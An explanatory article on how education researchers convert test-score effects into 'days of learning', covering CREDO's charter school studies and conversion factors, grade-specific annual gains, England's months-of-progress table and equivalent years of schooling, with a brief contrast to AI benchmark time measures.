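# Converting score gains into time: the "days of learning" metric and AI benchmark reports

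## What a "days of learning" figure contains

Days of learning is a unit education researchers use to report differences in test scores. They take the difference between two groups of students, divide it by the amount they assume students gain in a school year, and express the result as a share of that year, in days, weeks or months. According to *The Time Trap* (Betebenner and DePascale, 2024), this old practice came back into wide use during the COVID-19 pandemic because everyone from parents to policymakers was asking how long students would need to recover. People who compare AI models now do something similar when they describe one model as months behind another.

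A much-cited American example comes from *As a Matter of Fact* (Raymond, Woodworth and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Education Outcomes (CREDO). It compared the yearly progress of more than 1.8 million students in charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the ordinary district system, with that of similar students in nearby traditional public schools. It reported that charter students gained six extra days of learning a year in mathematics and 16 in reading. The researchers calculated these figures by converting differences in test scores into days, not by counting days spent in a classroom.

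In standard deviations, the unit researchers ordinarily use, the differences were about 0.01 in mathematics and 0.03 in reading, according to Ferrare (2023) in *NEPC Review*. Ferrare called the mathematics effect trivial and the reading effect small.

### From a score to a standardised effect

The size of a test score depends on the scale the test's makers chose. In 2017, the average fourth-grader in an American public school scored about 239 in mathematics on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students across the country. Another test might put the same child at 500. A five-point difference therefore means little unless the reader knows how much scores usually vary from student to student.

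The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. *The "Days of Learning" Metric for Educational Evaluation* (Camilli, 2025) gives an SD of about 32 points for the 2017 fourth-grade mathematics test. If the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of students scored within one SD of the average, or between roughly 207 and 271.

Dividing a score difference by the SD gives the standardised effect. If one group averages 239 points and a comparable group averages 242.2, the difference is 3.2 points and the standardised effect is 0.10 SD. Because the points cancel out, researchers can compare results from different tests, and a study that pools many states' tests needs some conversion of this kind. An effect of 0.01 SD, the size of the charter schools' advantage in mathematics, would be about a third of a point on the NAEP scale.

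Percentiles also show how large the gains are. One year in a charter school would move a student from the 50th percentile, which means scoring higher than half of all students, to the 50.4th in mathematics and the 51st in reading, according to Chalkbeat's *What did a big new study of charter schools really find?* The same article quotes the Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which wrote that charter schools were "blowing away their traditional school competition in student performance". The board probably would not have written that about a gain described as 0.4 percentile points.

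Chalkbeat points out that small effects can still matter, because raising achievement even slightly is difficult and these effects apply to a great many students. But even a small error in the comparison could distort an effect of 0.01 SD. Raymond and colleagues paired each charter student with "virtual twins", students of the same background and with similar earlier scores, from schools the charter student would otherwise have attended. Ferrare notes that the earlier scores of a pair could differ by up to 0.10 SD, ten times the mathematics effect. These differences would mostly cancel out over millions of records unless they tended to favour one side. Twins may also differ in ways the records do not show, such as their parents' motivation. When CREDO tried a different statistical method on its 2013 data, the charter schools' mathematics result was about 12 days lower. A shift of that size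 would turn the 2023 gain of six days into a loss of six days.

The mathematics result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But with more than 6.5 million student records, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

### Dividing by a year's gain

To get from a standardised effect to a length of time, one needs to know how fast scores normally rise. The annual gain is the average score increase over one school year, usually in SDs. Kuhfeld, Diliberti and colleagues (2023), in *Typical learning for whom?*, calculate it by subtracting the average score in one grade from the average in the next and dividing by the SD of the two grades combined. The annual gain is one example of a reference rate, the growth per unit of time by which one divides a score difference. An American school year has about 180 days, so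 the formula is:

days of learning = (standardised effect ÷ annual gain) × 180

If an effect is 0.10 SD and students gain 0.31 SD a year, the effect equals 0.10/0.31, or 0.32, of a school year, which is 58 days of a 180-day year. In the charter study, students at virtual charter schools, which teach online, gained 58 fewer days in reading than their twins, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

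Researchers who convert many effects usually divide 180 by the annual gain once and reuse the result as a conversion factor, the number of days equivalent to one SD. CREDO uses a factor of 578 days, which it attributes to nationwide NAEP growth data. This factor implies an annual gain of about 0.31 SD. Dividing a number of days by the factor converts it back to SD, so CREDO's six days is 0.010 SD and its 16 days is 0.028 SD.

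A "days of learning" figure depends as much on the annual gain as on the effect, though readers generally see neither. Kuhfeld and colleagues work through a widely reported estimate that students lost 35% of a school year, or 63 days, to the pandemic. It came from dividing a 0.14 SD drop in scores from pre-pandemic levels by an annual gain of 0.40 SD, taken from a 2008 study. With CREDO's implied gain of 0.31 SD, the same drop would equal 81 days.

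CREDO explains the unit to general readers without this arithmetic. A student who scores exactly at the average in both fourth and fifth grade has, by definition, made 180 days of progress. A student who gains more has learned as if the 180-day school year had been some number of days longer. This interpretation is valid only under certain conditions.

The gain in the denominator should come from students who resemble those in the study. Measured in standard deviations, young children gain far more in a year than teenagers do, and low scorers often gain more than high scorers. Kuhfeld and colleagues advise researchers to compare the students in their study with the national sample on achievement, race or ethnicity, and gender before using a national average.

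The formula also treats every school day as worth the same amount, 1/180 of the annual gain. Camilli describes a sawtooth pattern instead, in which scores rise during the school year and fall over the summer. Suppose, for illustration, that students gain 0.45 SD between autumn and spring and lose 0.14 SD over the summer. The formula converts an effect of 0.10 SD into 58 days because it uses their net gain of 0.31 SD from one spring to the next. At the rate these students learn in class, gaining 0.10 SD takes 40 days.

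The metric also requires equal differences in score to represent equal amounts of learning, which is hard to establish when tests cover different material. In Camilli's example, one year's test covers basic number operations and a later one covers decimals and fractions.

Researchers accept these conditions, or overlook them, because the alternative is a number that most people cannot use. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives the example of a programme with an effect of 0.13 SD and concedes that it is not obvious whether a school district should expand it or shut it down. Goldhaber, Kane and McEachin (2022), in *Translating Test Achievement Losses into Instructional Weeks and Earnings*, say they convert their results into weeks because many people who work in schools will not understand standard deviations well. Time is a natural substitute,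 because schools already divide their work into terms and years. Even Kuhfeld and colleagues, who have publicly criticised the metric, say they occasionally use it when being understood seems to outweigh its drawbacks.

Readers take the time literally. In 2015 CREDO reported that online charter schools had an effect of −180 days in mathematics, and the Washington Post concluded, fairly given the number, that it was as if the students had not attended school at all. When RAND redid the conversion with fewer assumptions, the loss came to 128 days, which is still very bad but leaves room for some learning. In Florida the 2015 figure was about −325 days, which by CREDO's own explanation means that students learned as if they had attended school for −145 days.

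A milder and probably more common misreading is to take the figure as a forecast of how long catching up will take. Betebenner and DePascale argue that people inevitably do this when they hear that students are six weeks behind. But the formula only restates a gap using the pace at which some reference group learned in the past, and students trying to catch up may go faster or slower than that, depending on what their schools do.

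### Learning time, frontier time and task time

The 58 days in the worked example are learning time, meaning how long students typically take to gain that much. Figures about AI models also use days, months and hours, and some look exactly like days of learning, but they measure other things.

Frontier time is how long the frontier, the best score any released AI model has reached so far, took to rise by a given amount. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days passed before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Those are calendar days between companies' releases, about a quarter of a year, and they reflect the pace of the AI industry rather than any student's progress. Ninety-three days of learning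 would be more than half a school year and, at CREDO's factor, a difference of 0.16 SD between groups of students.

Task time is how long a skilled person needs to do a particular piece of work. The best-known figures appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI-testing organisation METR updates as new models come out. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the estimate was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 would usually need less time than that, since AI agents tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimate also excludes the time people need to learn the skills involved, such as the roughly five years of relevant experience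 that the professionals had on average.

A single result can have all three kinds of time attached to it. Suppose students and AI models take the same mathematics test, and a new model beats the previous best by 0.10 SD of the students' scores. At the students' annual gain of 0.31 SD, the improvement equals 58 school days of learning time. If the best models had been improving on this test by 1.2 SD a year, it equals one month of frontier time. A skilled adult might need four minutes for a typical question, and the new model doesn't change that.

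## Building the conversion factor

CREDO's factor of 578 days per SD depends on one estimate of how much American students' scores rise between fourth and eighth grade. Those four school years contain 720 school days. If scores rise by 1 SD in that time, 1 SD is worth 720 days and the annual gain is 0.25 SD. If they rise by a little under 1.25 SD, 1 SD is worth 578 days and the annual gain is 0.31 SD. CREDO used 720 days in 2013 and 2015 and 578 in 2023.

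### Where the 720 days came from

The education blog Jersey Jazzman examined the conversion tables in CREDO's 2013 national study and its 2015 study of charter schools in 41 urban regions. Both tables equate 0.25 SD with 180 days, or 720 days per SD. CREDO used the same rate in a worked example in September 2015. Students in poverty gained 0.10 SD less in mathematics than students who were not poor, which CREDO converted to 72 fewer days of learning a year.

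The 2015 study cites research on a different subject as its source for the 0.25 SD. *Achievement Growth* (Hanushek, Peterson and Woessmann, 2012) compared how quickly average test scores improved in 49 countries between 1995 and 2009. CREDO cites the shorter version, *Is the U.S. Catching Up?*, published in Education Next. American scores rose by 0.22 SD over the 14 years. To illustrate the size of that gain, the researchers wrote that students typically gain about 1 SD between fourth and eighth grade, or about 0.25 SD a year, so the country had improved by nearly a year's worth of learning.

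They called this a rule of thumb and gave no calculation or source for it. Readers couldn't derive it from the main analysis either, because they rescaled each grade's results so that American students in 2000 averaged 500. On that scale, fourth-graders and eighth-graders have the same average, so it doesn't show the growth between those grades.

A rough figure was good enough for ranking countries. With an annual gain of 0.31 SD, the American improvement would shrink from 0.9 of a year to 0.7, but every other country's would shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same. CREDO needed a more exact figure because it published results to the nearest day.

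The 2013 study's citation leads even further from a calculation. Jersey Jazzman traced it to a 2006 handbook chapter on teacher quality by Hanushek and Rivkin, and from there to a 1992 study by Hanushek of family size and children's achievement. According to the chapter, the best teachers get a year and a half of learning out of their students in a single year, while the worst get half a year. That describes differences between teachers, but does not establish how many SDs make up a year of learning.

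Woessmann (2016) later gave the rule of thumb as a quarter to a third of an SD per year. That equals 720 to 540 days per SD, a range that includes both of CREDO's factors.

### How CREDO answered its critics

In a 2015 review of the urban study for the National Education Policy Center, Andrew Maul wrote that CREDO had not sufficiently justified its use of days of learning. CREDO replied in June that it preferred to write for a non-technical audience and had described the calculation in terms lay readers could follow. It said it directed experts to the 2012 article, but that article gives only the rule of thumb for the conversion.

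In September CREDO conceded further that the conversion was "still young" and would benefit from refinement, and said it was examining the latest NAEP data. It also agreed that the relationship between effects and days was probably not linear at the extremes, so an effect ten times as large might not be worth ten times as many days. A single factor cannot account for this, so the conversion is least trustworthy for the largest effects. In the same reply, CREDO wrote that the 0.25 SD was based on NAEP data, although the article attributes it only to "most measures of student performance".

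CREDO also defended dividing by a year's gain. Maul had objected that attending a charter school explained only 0.08% of the variation in students' growth. CREDO answered that poverty explained only 0.18% on the same measure, and few people would call poverty trivial. It argued that the effect should be compared with what a typical student learns in a year. In mathematics, the urban charter schools' effect of 0.055 SD was 22% of that annual gain.

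This is easier to interpret than a share of variation, and CREDO is right that a small share can still matter. But the argument depends heavily on the annual gain. If students gain 0.31 SD a year, the 22% becomes 18%, and the 40 days of learning become 32.

### The switch to 578 days

CREDO seems to have lowered the factor by 2017. In its study of Texas charter schools that year, which Jersey Jazzman discusses, CREDO converted a reading effect of 0.03 SD into 17 days; at 720 days per SD, the result would have been 22. By 2023, CREDO was stating the new factor openly in a technical explanation that Camilli quotes.

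Switching from 720 to 578 days per SD cuts any converted effect by about a fifth, even if students' scores stay the same. Network for Public Education's *In Fact or Fallacy* (2023), a critique by an advocacy group for public schools, gives CREDO's 2023 effects as 0.011 SD in mathematics and 0.028 SD in reading. At 578 days per SD, these convert to the published 6 and 16 days. At 720, they would have been 8 and 20. To its credit, CREDO made its own headline results smaller, after promising in 2015 to look at the NAEP data again.

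The switch makes older and newer reports hard to compare. Online charter schools were 180 days behind in mathematics in CREDO's 2015 study and 124 days behind in 2023, which would have been about 154 days at the old factor. To compare a figure from the 2013 or 2015 reports with a recent one, readers have to multiply the older figure by 0.80. They could easily miss this, because CREDO's *How we approached this third national study* lists only one change of method since the earlier national studies, which is that researchers now match charter students to a new set of comparison students each year.

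Changing the conversion factor by a fifth can be enough to reverse a conclusion. In the Shanker Blog's *Estimated Versus Actual Days of Learning in Charter School Studies*, Matthew Di Carlo compared converted days with the time students actually spent in school. A study of New York City charter schools that admitted students by lottery found yearly effects of 0.09 SD in mathematics and 0.06 SD in reading. Di Carlo converted these to about 70 and 40 days using CREDO's old factor.

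The same schools were open for 192 days a year instead of 180, and for eight hours a day instead of six and a half, which adds roughly 56 school days of ordinary length. Students therefore appeared to have gained more in mathematics than the additional time would suggest, and less in reading. At 578 days per SD, however, the effects are 52 days in mathematics and 35 in reading, both below the 56 days added.

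### Rebuilding the factor from national test scores

Camilli reconstructed the factor from NAEP averages. In mathematics, fourth-graders averaged 239.16 points and eighth-graders 281.96, a difference of 42.80 points. In standard deviations the difference is 1.21. Students take four school years, or 720 school days, to get from one grade to the other, so:

720 days ÷ 121 hundredths of an SD = 5.95 days per 0.01 SD

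Camilli's own figure is 5.94, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. The same calculation for reading gives 5.97. These figures amount to 594 and 597 days for a full SD, compared with CREDO's 578.

The remaining gap of about 3% could come from the choice of SD. A difference of 42.80 points equals 1.21 SD only if the SD is about 35.4 points. An SD of 34.4, one point lower, would produce CREDO's 578 days. The fourth-grade SD is about 32, so Camilli's calculation probably also reflects a wider spread of scores in eighth grade. With the fourth-grade SD alone, the gain over the four years would be 1.34 SD and the factor would be 538 days. CREDO may also have used a different year's results.

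For most purposes the gap is too small to matter. The charter schools' mathematics effect is 6.4 days at CREDO's factor and 6.5 at Camilli's. The reconstruction supports CREDO's arithmetic and suggests that 0.31 SD describes NAEP scores better than the old 0.25 did. It does not show whether the difference between the two grades' scores is a good measure of what students learn.

One problem is that the two averages come from different children. NAEP does not follow individual students, and Camilli's calculation compares fourth-graders with eighth-graders in the same year. An analysis published by Brookings instead compares eighth-graders in 2017 with fourth-graders in 2013, who belong to the same birth cohort. When fourth-grade scores are rising, a same-year comparison can make growth look too small, because the fourth-graders start from a higher level than the eighth-graders did four years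 earlier. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose steeply between the mid-1990s and 2011, as Hanushek and colleagues note.

Subtracting one grade's average from another's also makes sense only on a vertical scale, one designed to make scores from different grades comparable. According to a 2007 account quoted by Jersey Jazzman, NAEP's designers tried to link the fourth-, eighth- and twelfth-grade tests this way but gave up because comparisons across so many years were "largely meaningless". Camilli's point that tests in different grades cover different mathematics is another reason to doubt such comparisons.

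Even on a perfect scale, two averages four grades apart would give only one growth rate for all four years. CREDO applies that rate to students from the early grades through high school, although annual gains shrink considerably as children get older.

### State tests or a national test

CREDO's explanation for general readers describes a different calculation, in which CREDO works out average yearly progress for each grade from each state's own tests. The explanation does not mention NAEP.

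If CREDO did exactly this, it would have a separate factor for each state, subject and pair of grades. An effect of 0.10 SD would convert to more days in a grade where students normally gain little than in one where they gain a lot. The technical explanation instead gives a single factor for all of them.

State test results alone are often not enough to do the calculation in the plain-language version. A student who scores at the average two years running has kept pace with other students, but the scores don't show how much any of them learned. Measuring that requires both tests to be on a vertical scale, and according to Jersey Jazzman, many of the state tests in CREDO's earlier studies appear not to have been. The problem is worse in high school, where students often take an exam at the end of a particular course. CREDO notes that states give these exams in different grades and at different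 intervals after the previous test. The state tests can show that one group gained 0.01 SD more than another, but CREDO needs a figure from elsewhere to convert that difference into time.

In the 2023 summary, Raymond and colleagues describe the benchmark in yet another way, assigning 180 days of learning to the matched students in traditional public schools. Those students resemble the charter students, who tend to have lower scores than their former classmates when they enrol. The matched students may not gain 0.31 SD a year. If they gain 0.40 SD, an extra 0.01 SD equals 4.5 days of learning for them, not 5.8.

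### Growth within one grade

Camilli also considers whether days of learning should refer to growth within a school year. The gain from fourth to eighth grade includes four summers and their learning losses, whereas a gain measured from autumn to spring of the same grade excludes the summer.

As an example, Camilli uses a gain of 0.89 SD from autumn to spring, taken from a table of test norms on a school district's website. That gain over 180 days equals about two days per 0.01 SD, roughly a third of CREDO's rate. With Camilli's figure, the charter schools' advantage would be two days in mathematics and six in reading.

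The right rate depends on what the days are supposed to mean. CREDO compares each student's spring score with their score from the previous spring. That interval starts with the summer and ends with the school year, so students have not yet had a summer to forget anything extra a charter school taught them that year. To find how many extra school days would have taught them the same amount, one should divide the effect by the gain from autumn to spring. Dividing by the gain from spring to spring gives the effect as a share of a year's net progress. CREDO calculates this share and then describes it as extra time at school.

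The 0.89 SD is nevertheless a weak basis for a new factor. Students who gained 0.89 SD between autumn and spring but only 0.31 SD over the whole year would have to lose 0.58 SD every summer, nearly two-thirds of what they had just learned, which is hard to believe. Much of the gap probably arises because the two figures come from different tests and perhaps different grades. The district also appears to have posted national norms, which may not describe its own students. A usable factor of this kind would require autumn and spring scores from students similar to those in the study.

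### Months of progress in England

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that helps schools use research, converts effects into months. Its Toolkit summarises the evidence on more than 40 ways of improving teaching and learning, such as better feedback, homework and smaller classes. The current guide, *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit Guide* (2023), assigns each range of effects a whole number of months. An effect between 0.05 and 0.09 SD counts as one month of additional progress, 0.10 to 0.18 SD as two, 0.45 to 0.52 SD as six, and 0.96 to 1.00 SD as twelve. These thresholds have been in place since at least 2019, when a blog post, *It's time we changed*, gave the same values for five and twelve months.

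The foundation, like CREDO, converts effects to make them easier to understand. Evidence for Learning's *Using the Toolkits*, the guide to an Australian version, adds that the benchmark is average progress over a year. Neither guide explains why a year's progress should be about 1 SD, more than three times the annual gain behind CREDO's factor. The two organisations have chosen different denominators. English children presumably do not learn three times as fast as American ones, and the foundation draws on both British and international studies.

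CREDO's factor converts an effect of 0.10 SD to 58 days, or about a third of a school year. The foundation's table converts the same effect to two months, or a sixth of a year, which would be 30 days of a 180-day school year. Even that is more than the foundation's own benchmark implies. If a year's progress is 1 SD, then 0.10 SD is a tenth of a year, or 1.2 months, which the table rounds up to two.

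| Method | Annual gain | 0.10 SD | Charter mathematics, 0.011 SD | Charter reading, 0.028 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO, 2013 and 2015 | 0.25 SD | 72 days | 8 days | 20 days |
| CREDO, 2023 | 0.31 SD | 58 days | 6 days | 16 days |
| Camilli, between grades (NAEP mathematics) | 0.30 SD | 59 days | 7 days | 17 days |
| Camilli, within one grade | 0.89 SD | 20 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| Education Endowment Foundation | about 1 SD | 2 months | 0 months | 0 months |

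By the English table, both charter results are worth less than one month, and the guide labels effects of that size "Very low or no impact". Using whole months avoids suggesting that anyone can measure learning to the nearest day, but it creates jumps at the boundaries. An effect of 0.09 SD counts as one month and 0.10 SD as two, whereas CREDO's factor converts them to 52 and 58 days.

The choice of denominator matters less for the Toolkit's main purpose, which is to help schools compare approaches. Feedback has an average impact of six months and smaller classes two, and feedback would still rank higher if the foundation assumed that children gained 0.31 SD a year. The comparison can still be wrong because the underlying studies differ in quality and setting. *Communicating comparative findings from meta-analysis in educational research*, which uses the Toolkit as its example, recommends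 treating such comparisons "cautiously" but taking them seriously.

Comparing figures from the two systems can mislead, because the same effect converts to different amounts of time. CREDO would have converted an effect of 0.25 SD to a full school year in 2015 and to about 145 days, or four-fifths of a school year, in 2023. In England, the same effect converts to three months.

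## Choosing the annual gain for the grade, subject and test

American children gain about 1.5 SD in reading during first grade and about 0.2 SD during tenth grade. An effect of 0.10 SD therefore equals less than three weeks of school for first graders and more than half a school year for tenth graders. CREDO's factor and the English table don't reflect this difference, because each uses the same conversion for six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds.

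### How gains shrink with age

In *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* (2008), Bloom, Hill and colleagues calculated a widely used set of annual gains from the technical manuals of seven reading tests. These were the California Achievement Tests, the ninth and tenth editions of the Stanford Achievement Test, two versions of TerraNova, the Metropolitan Achievement Tests and the Gates-MacGinitie Reading Tests. The publishers gave the tests to national samples of students between 1991 and 2002. For mathematics, the researchers used the same tests except Gates-MacGinitie.

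On the California test, kindergarteners averaged 550 points in reading in the spring and first-graders averaged 614. The SD across the two grades was about 46 points, so the gain of 64 points was 1.39 SD. Bloom and colleagues repeated this calculation for every pair of neighbouring grades and averaged the results across tests, giving more weight to the more precise results. The table also shows how many days of learning an effect of 0.10 SD would equal at each gain.

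| Spring to spring | Reading gain | 0.10 SD in reading | Mathematics gain | 0.10 SD in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 SD | 12 days | 1.14 SD | 16 days |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 SD | 19 days | 1.03 SD | 17 days |
| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.60 SD | 30 days | 0.89 SD | 20 days |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 SD | 50 days | 0.52 SD | 35 days |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.40 SD | 45 days | 0.56 SD | 32 days |
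| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 SD | 56 days | 0.41 SD | 44 days |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.23 SD | 78 days | 0.30 SD | 60 days |
| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.26 SD | 69 days | 0.32 SD | 56 days |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 SD | 75 days | 0.22 SD | 82 days |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.19 SD | 95 days | 0.25 SD | 72 days |
| Grade 10 to 11 | 0.19 SD | 95 days | 0.14 SD | 129 days |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 SD | 300 days | 0.01 SD | 1,800 days |

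A reading programme that raises scores by 0.10 SD adds the equivalent of 12 days of learning in first grade and 69 in eighth. The figure in the bottom row is 1,800 days, or ten school years, because the annual gain used as the divisor is close to zero.

The annual gain also differs by subject, especially in the early grades. Third-graders gain 50% more in mathematics than in reading, so an effect that converts to 20 days of learning in mathematics converts to 30 in reading.

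CREDO's 0.31 SD is a reasonable average for part of this range. Between fourth and eighth grade, reading gains average 0.30 SD, which would give a factor of 595 days. Mathematics gains average 0.40 SD, which would give 450.

More days of learning do not mean that a programme has achieved something harder. Bloom and colleagues point out that adding to young children's rapid growth might be difficult, but that young children may also respond more readily to help. The annual gain reflects everything that happens to a child between one spring and the next, including reading at home and growing a year older as well as schooling.

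Like Camilli's reconstruction of CREDO's factor, these gains compare different children in different grades. Bloom and colleagues tested whether that mattered by following individual students in two large urban school districts. The two methods usually agreed to within 0.10 SD, and neither gave consistently larger gains. The clear exception was from ninth to tenth grade, where the gains in the two districts were 0.66 and 0.36 SD when comparing different students, but 0.42 and 0.08 SD when following the same students. Weaker students had probably dropped out before tenth grade, which raised the tenth-grade average. The national gain for that year is only 0.19 SD, so dropouts may have distorted it less.

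A difference of up to 0.10 SD is minor in first grade, where the gain is 1.52 SD, but in eighth grade it can be more than a third of the reading gain. The conversion is most sensitive to such differences for older students, for whom an effect of a given size also converts to the most days.

### Why the test matters

An average across seven tests also hides how much their annual gains differ. From fifth to sixth grade, reading scores rose by 0.46 SD on the California test and by 0.17 SD on the later version of TerraNova. An effect of 0.10 SD converts to 39 days of learning at the first rate and 106 at the second.

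Kuhfeld and colleagues, of the testing organisation NWEA and RAND, found similar disagreement between types of test. They compared Bloom and colleagues' figure for mathematics from fifth to sixth grade with figures from two newer sources. The first was three computer-adaptive tests (MAP Growth, i-Ready and Renaissance), which schools give during the year and which adjust the questions to each student. The second was 20 state tests on vertical scales.

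| Tests | Annual gain, grade 5 to 6 mathematics | 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Older national tests | 0.41 SD | 44 days |
| Computer-adaptive tests | 0.33 SD | 55 days |
| State tests | 0.24 SD | 75 days |

Annual gains also differ greatly from one state test to another. Between sixth and seventh grade, students gain almost nothing on one state's test and more than 0.50 SD on another's. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests, since it is hard to believe that children in one state learn nothing in seventh grade while children elsewhere learn faster than the national average for fifth-graders.

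One explanation is the way test makers build a vertical scale. They commonly put some of the same questions on the tests for two neighbouring grades. The more the older students outperform the younger ones on these questions, the larger the gain on the scale, so the result can depend on which questions the grades share. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, found that questions from the upper grade tended to imply the most growth, which makes sense if the younger students have not yet studied the material. But those questions were also more likely to undermine the comparison between grades.

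These design choices are also relevant to the slowdown in the first table. Sanford Student, who assembled the 20 state tests, discussed this connection in a 2022 article, *Vertical scales, deceleration, and empirical benchmarks for growth*. Teenagers may actually improve more slowly in reading and mathematics than young children. But Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the broad tests behind the benchmarks may also contain too little advanced material to measure what older students learn. For example, a tenth-grader who spends the year on trigonometry will gain little on a test made up mostly of arithmetic and simple algebra.

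The SD stayed about the same from grade to grade on these seven tests, so Bloom and colleagues could rule out a wider spread of scores among older children as the reason their annual gains, measured in SDs, were smaller. With a larger SD, the same gain in points would be a smaller fraction of an SD. They left out another well-known test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, partly because its SD changed from grade to grade.

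These gains can still be useful because researchers often measure their effects on the same kinds of test. If a test is insensitive to what eighth-graders learn, it may understate both a programme's effect and the normal annual gain, so dividing one by the other can cancel some of the error. This works only if both numbers come from the same test. Dividing an effect measured on an insensitive state test by the annual gain of 0.41 SD on the older national tests would give too small a result.

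Kuhfeld and colleagues therefore recommend taking the annual gain from the test that measured the effect, provided the test has a vertical scale, has been in use long enough to show normal growth and has not changed substantially over that time. Otherwise, they suggest using published benchmarks. They also advise against calculating typical growth from a test that skips grades, such as NAEP, and this advice rules out CREDO's factor.

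### The time-indexed effect size

If the right gain depends on the grade, researchers could build the grade into the measure from the start. Lee, Finn and Liu, in *Time-Indexed Effect Size Metric for K-12 Reading and Math Education Evaluation*, propose a measure that they write as d′, to distinguish it from d, a common symbol for the standardised effect. It answers the question of how much longer the comparison group would need to reach the score that the treated group has already reached:

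d′ = (treated group's final score − comparison group's final score) ÷ comparison group's growth per school year

Suppose two groups of fifth-graders start the year with the same average reading score. By spring the comparison group has gained 0.50 SD and the treated group 0.60 SD. At the same pace, the comparison group would need another fifth of a school year to gain the remaining 0.10 SD, so d′ is 0.2 years, or 36 days. This is the days-of-learning formula with the comparison group's own annual gain as the denominator.

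However, a comparison group can be unusual. Lee and colleagues cite Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that compared small classes with full-size ones. To reassure parents whose children had missed out on small classes, the organisers took several students out of the full-size classes. If that helped the remaining students learn faster, dividing the small-class gain by their growth would give too few months for an ordinary school. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking the comparison group's growth against national growth, and using national growth where a study tested students only at the end.

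*Time-indexed Effect Size for P-12 Reading and Math Program Evaluation* (Lee, Finn and Liu, 2012) calculated new national gains from three federal surveys that followed the same children over several years. Scaled to a ten-month school year, the reading gains were 1.66 SD in kindergarten, 0.54 in fourth grade, 0.20 in eighth and 0.06 in twelfth. If small classes raised reading scores by 0.20 SD, the effect would equal about one month of learning in kindergarten, four months in fourth grade, a full school year in eighth and more than three years in twelfth.

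Lee and colleagues' annual gains decline across the grades, as Bloom and colleagues' do, but the two sets can differ widely in individual grades. In fourth-grade reading, the gain is 0.54 SD in Lee and colleagues' estimates and 0.36 in Bloom and colleagues'. In eleventh-grade mathematics, the gains are 0.67 and 0.14 SD respectively, so an effect of 0.10 SD would equal either 27 days of learning or 129. The surveys did not test every grade, and Lee and colleagues estimated eleventh grade by interpolation. An interpolated gain should lie between its neighbours, but 0.67 is higher than both tenth grade's 0.47 and twelfth grade's 0.15, so it deserves some suspicion.

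Dividing by a grade-specific annual gain can also change how an effect appears to develop over time. Lee and colleagues reanalysed a study that followed Spanish-speaking children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Some learned in English from the start, with support, and others began in a bilingual programme. The English group's reading advantage shrank by more than half when measured in standard deviations, but in years of learning it shrank until second grade and then grew.

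| Grade | English group's advantage | Annual reading gain | Advantage in school years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 0.54 SD | 1.66 SD | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 SD | 1.76 SD | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 SD | 1.23 SD | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 SD | 0.81 SD | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 SD | 0.54 SD | 0.46 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit fades less than the SD figures suggest. They have a point, because a fourth-grader who is 0.25 SD behind would need longer to catch up than a kindergartener who is 0.54 SD behind. But by the end of fourth grade the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the largest figure in the last column comes from dividing an effect that could be due to chance by a small annual gain.

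The measure can also account for differences between groups of students. The University at Buffalo, which hosts an online calculator for d′, uses the gap between Black and white fourth-graders in mathematics, about 0.9 SD, as an example. Black fourth-graders gain about 0.7 SD a year, so the gap equals 1.3 school years of their growth. They would need that long to reach the white students' present level, though the white students would also have made gains by then.

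### Equivalent years of schooling

Outside the United States, researchers often have no annual gains to use. Few countries have tests that follow growth from grade to grade, and Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, knew of no international test that did. They estimated the gains from adults instead, by comparing the reading scores of 10,665 people with between one and twelve years of schooling. The scores came from a World Bank survey that tested people aged 15 to 64 in the cities of Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam.

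They did this in two ways. First, they averaged the scores of people with each number of years of schooling, then averaged the differences between one year and the next. Second, they used a regression to estimate the value of a year of schooling while controlling for age and gender. They expressed both results as the number of years of schooling associated with a difference of 1 SD in reading.

| Country | Years per SD, simple averages | Years per SD, regression |
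|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Colombia | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Ghana | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| Kenya | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Vietnam | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| All five | 6.8 | 6.5 or 4.7 |

A programme with an effect of 0.10 SD is worth 1.3 years of schooling in Bolivia and about half a year in Colombia when the annual gain is calculated from simple averages. The order reverses when the gain is estimated by regression. The method matters as much as the country, and neither column reliably ranks school systems. The figures themselves are also in some doubt, because Evans and Yuan give 7.3 years for Ghana by simple averages in their text but 10.1 in their table.

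Pooling the countries gives 4.7 to 6.8 years of schooling per SD, or an annual gain of 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The pooled regression gives 4.7 years, or 6.5 after allowing for differences between countries. Using simple averages, a year of schooling in Finland is worth about 0.3 SD, twice the lowest pooled gain. Evans and Yuan think programmes in poorer countries convert to so many years partly because schooling there is weak. They call the pooled figure a rule of thumb and do not expect it to be accurate everywhere.

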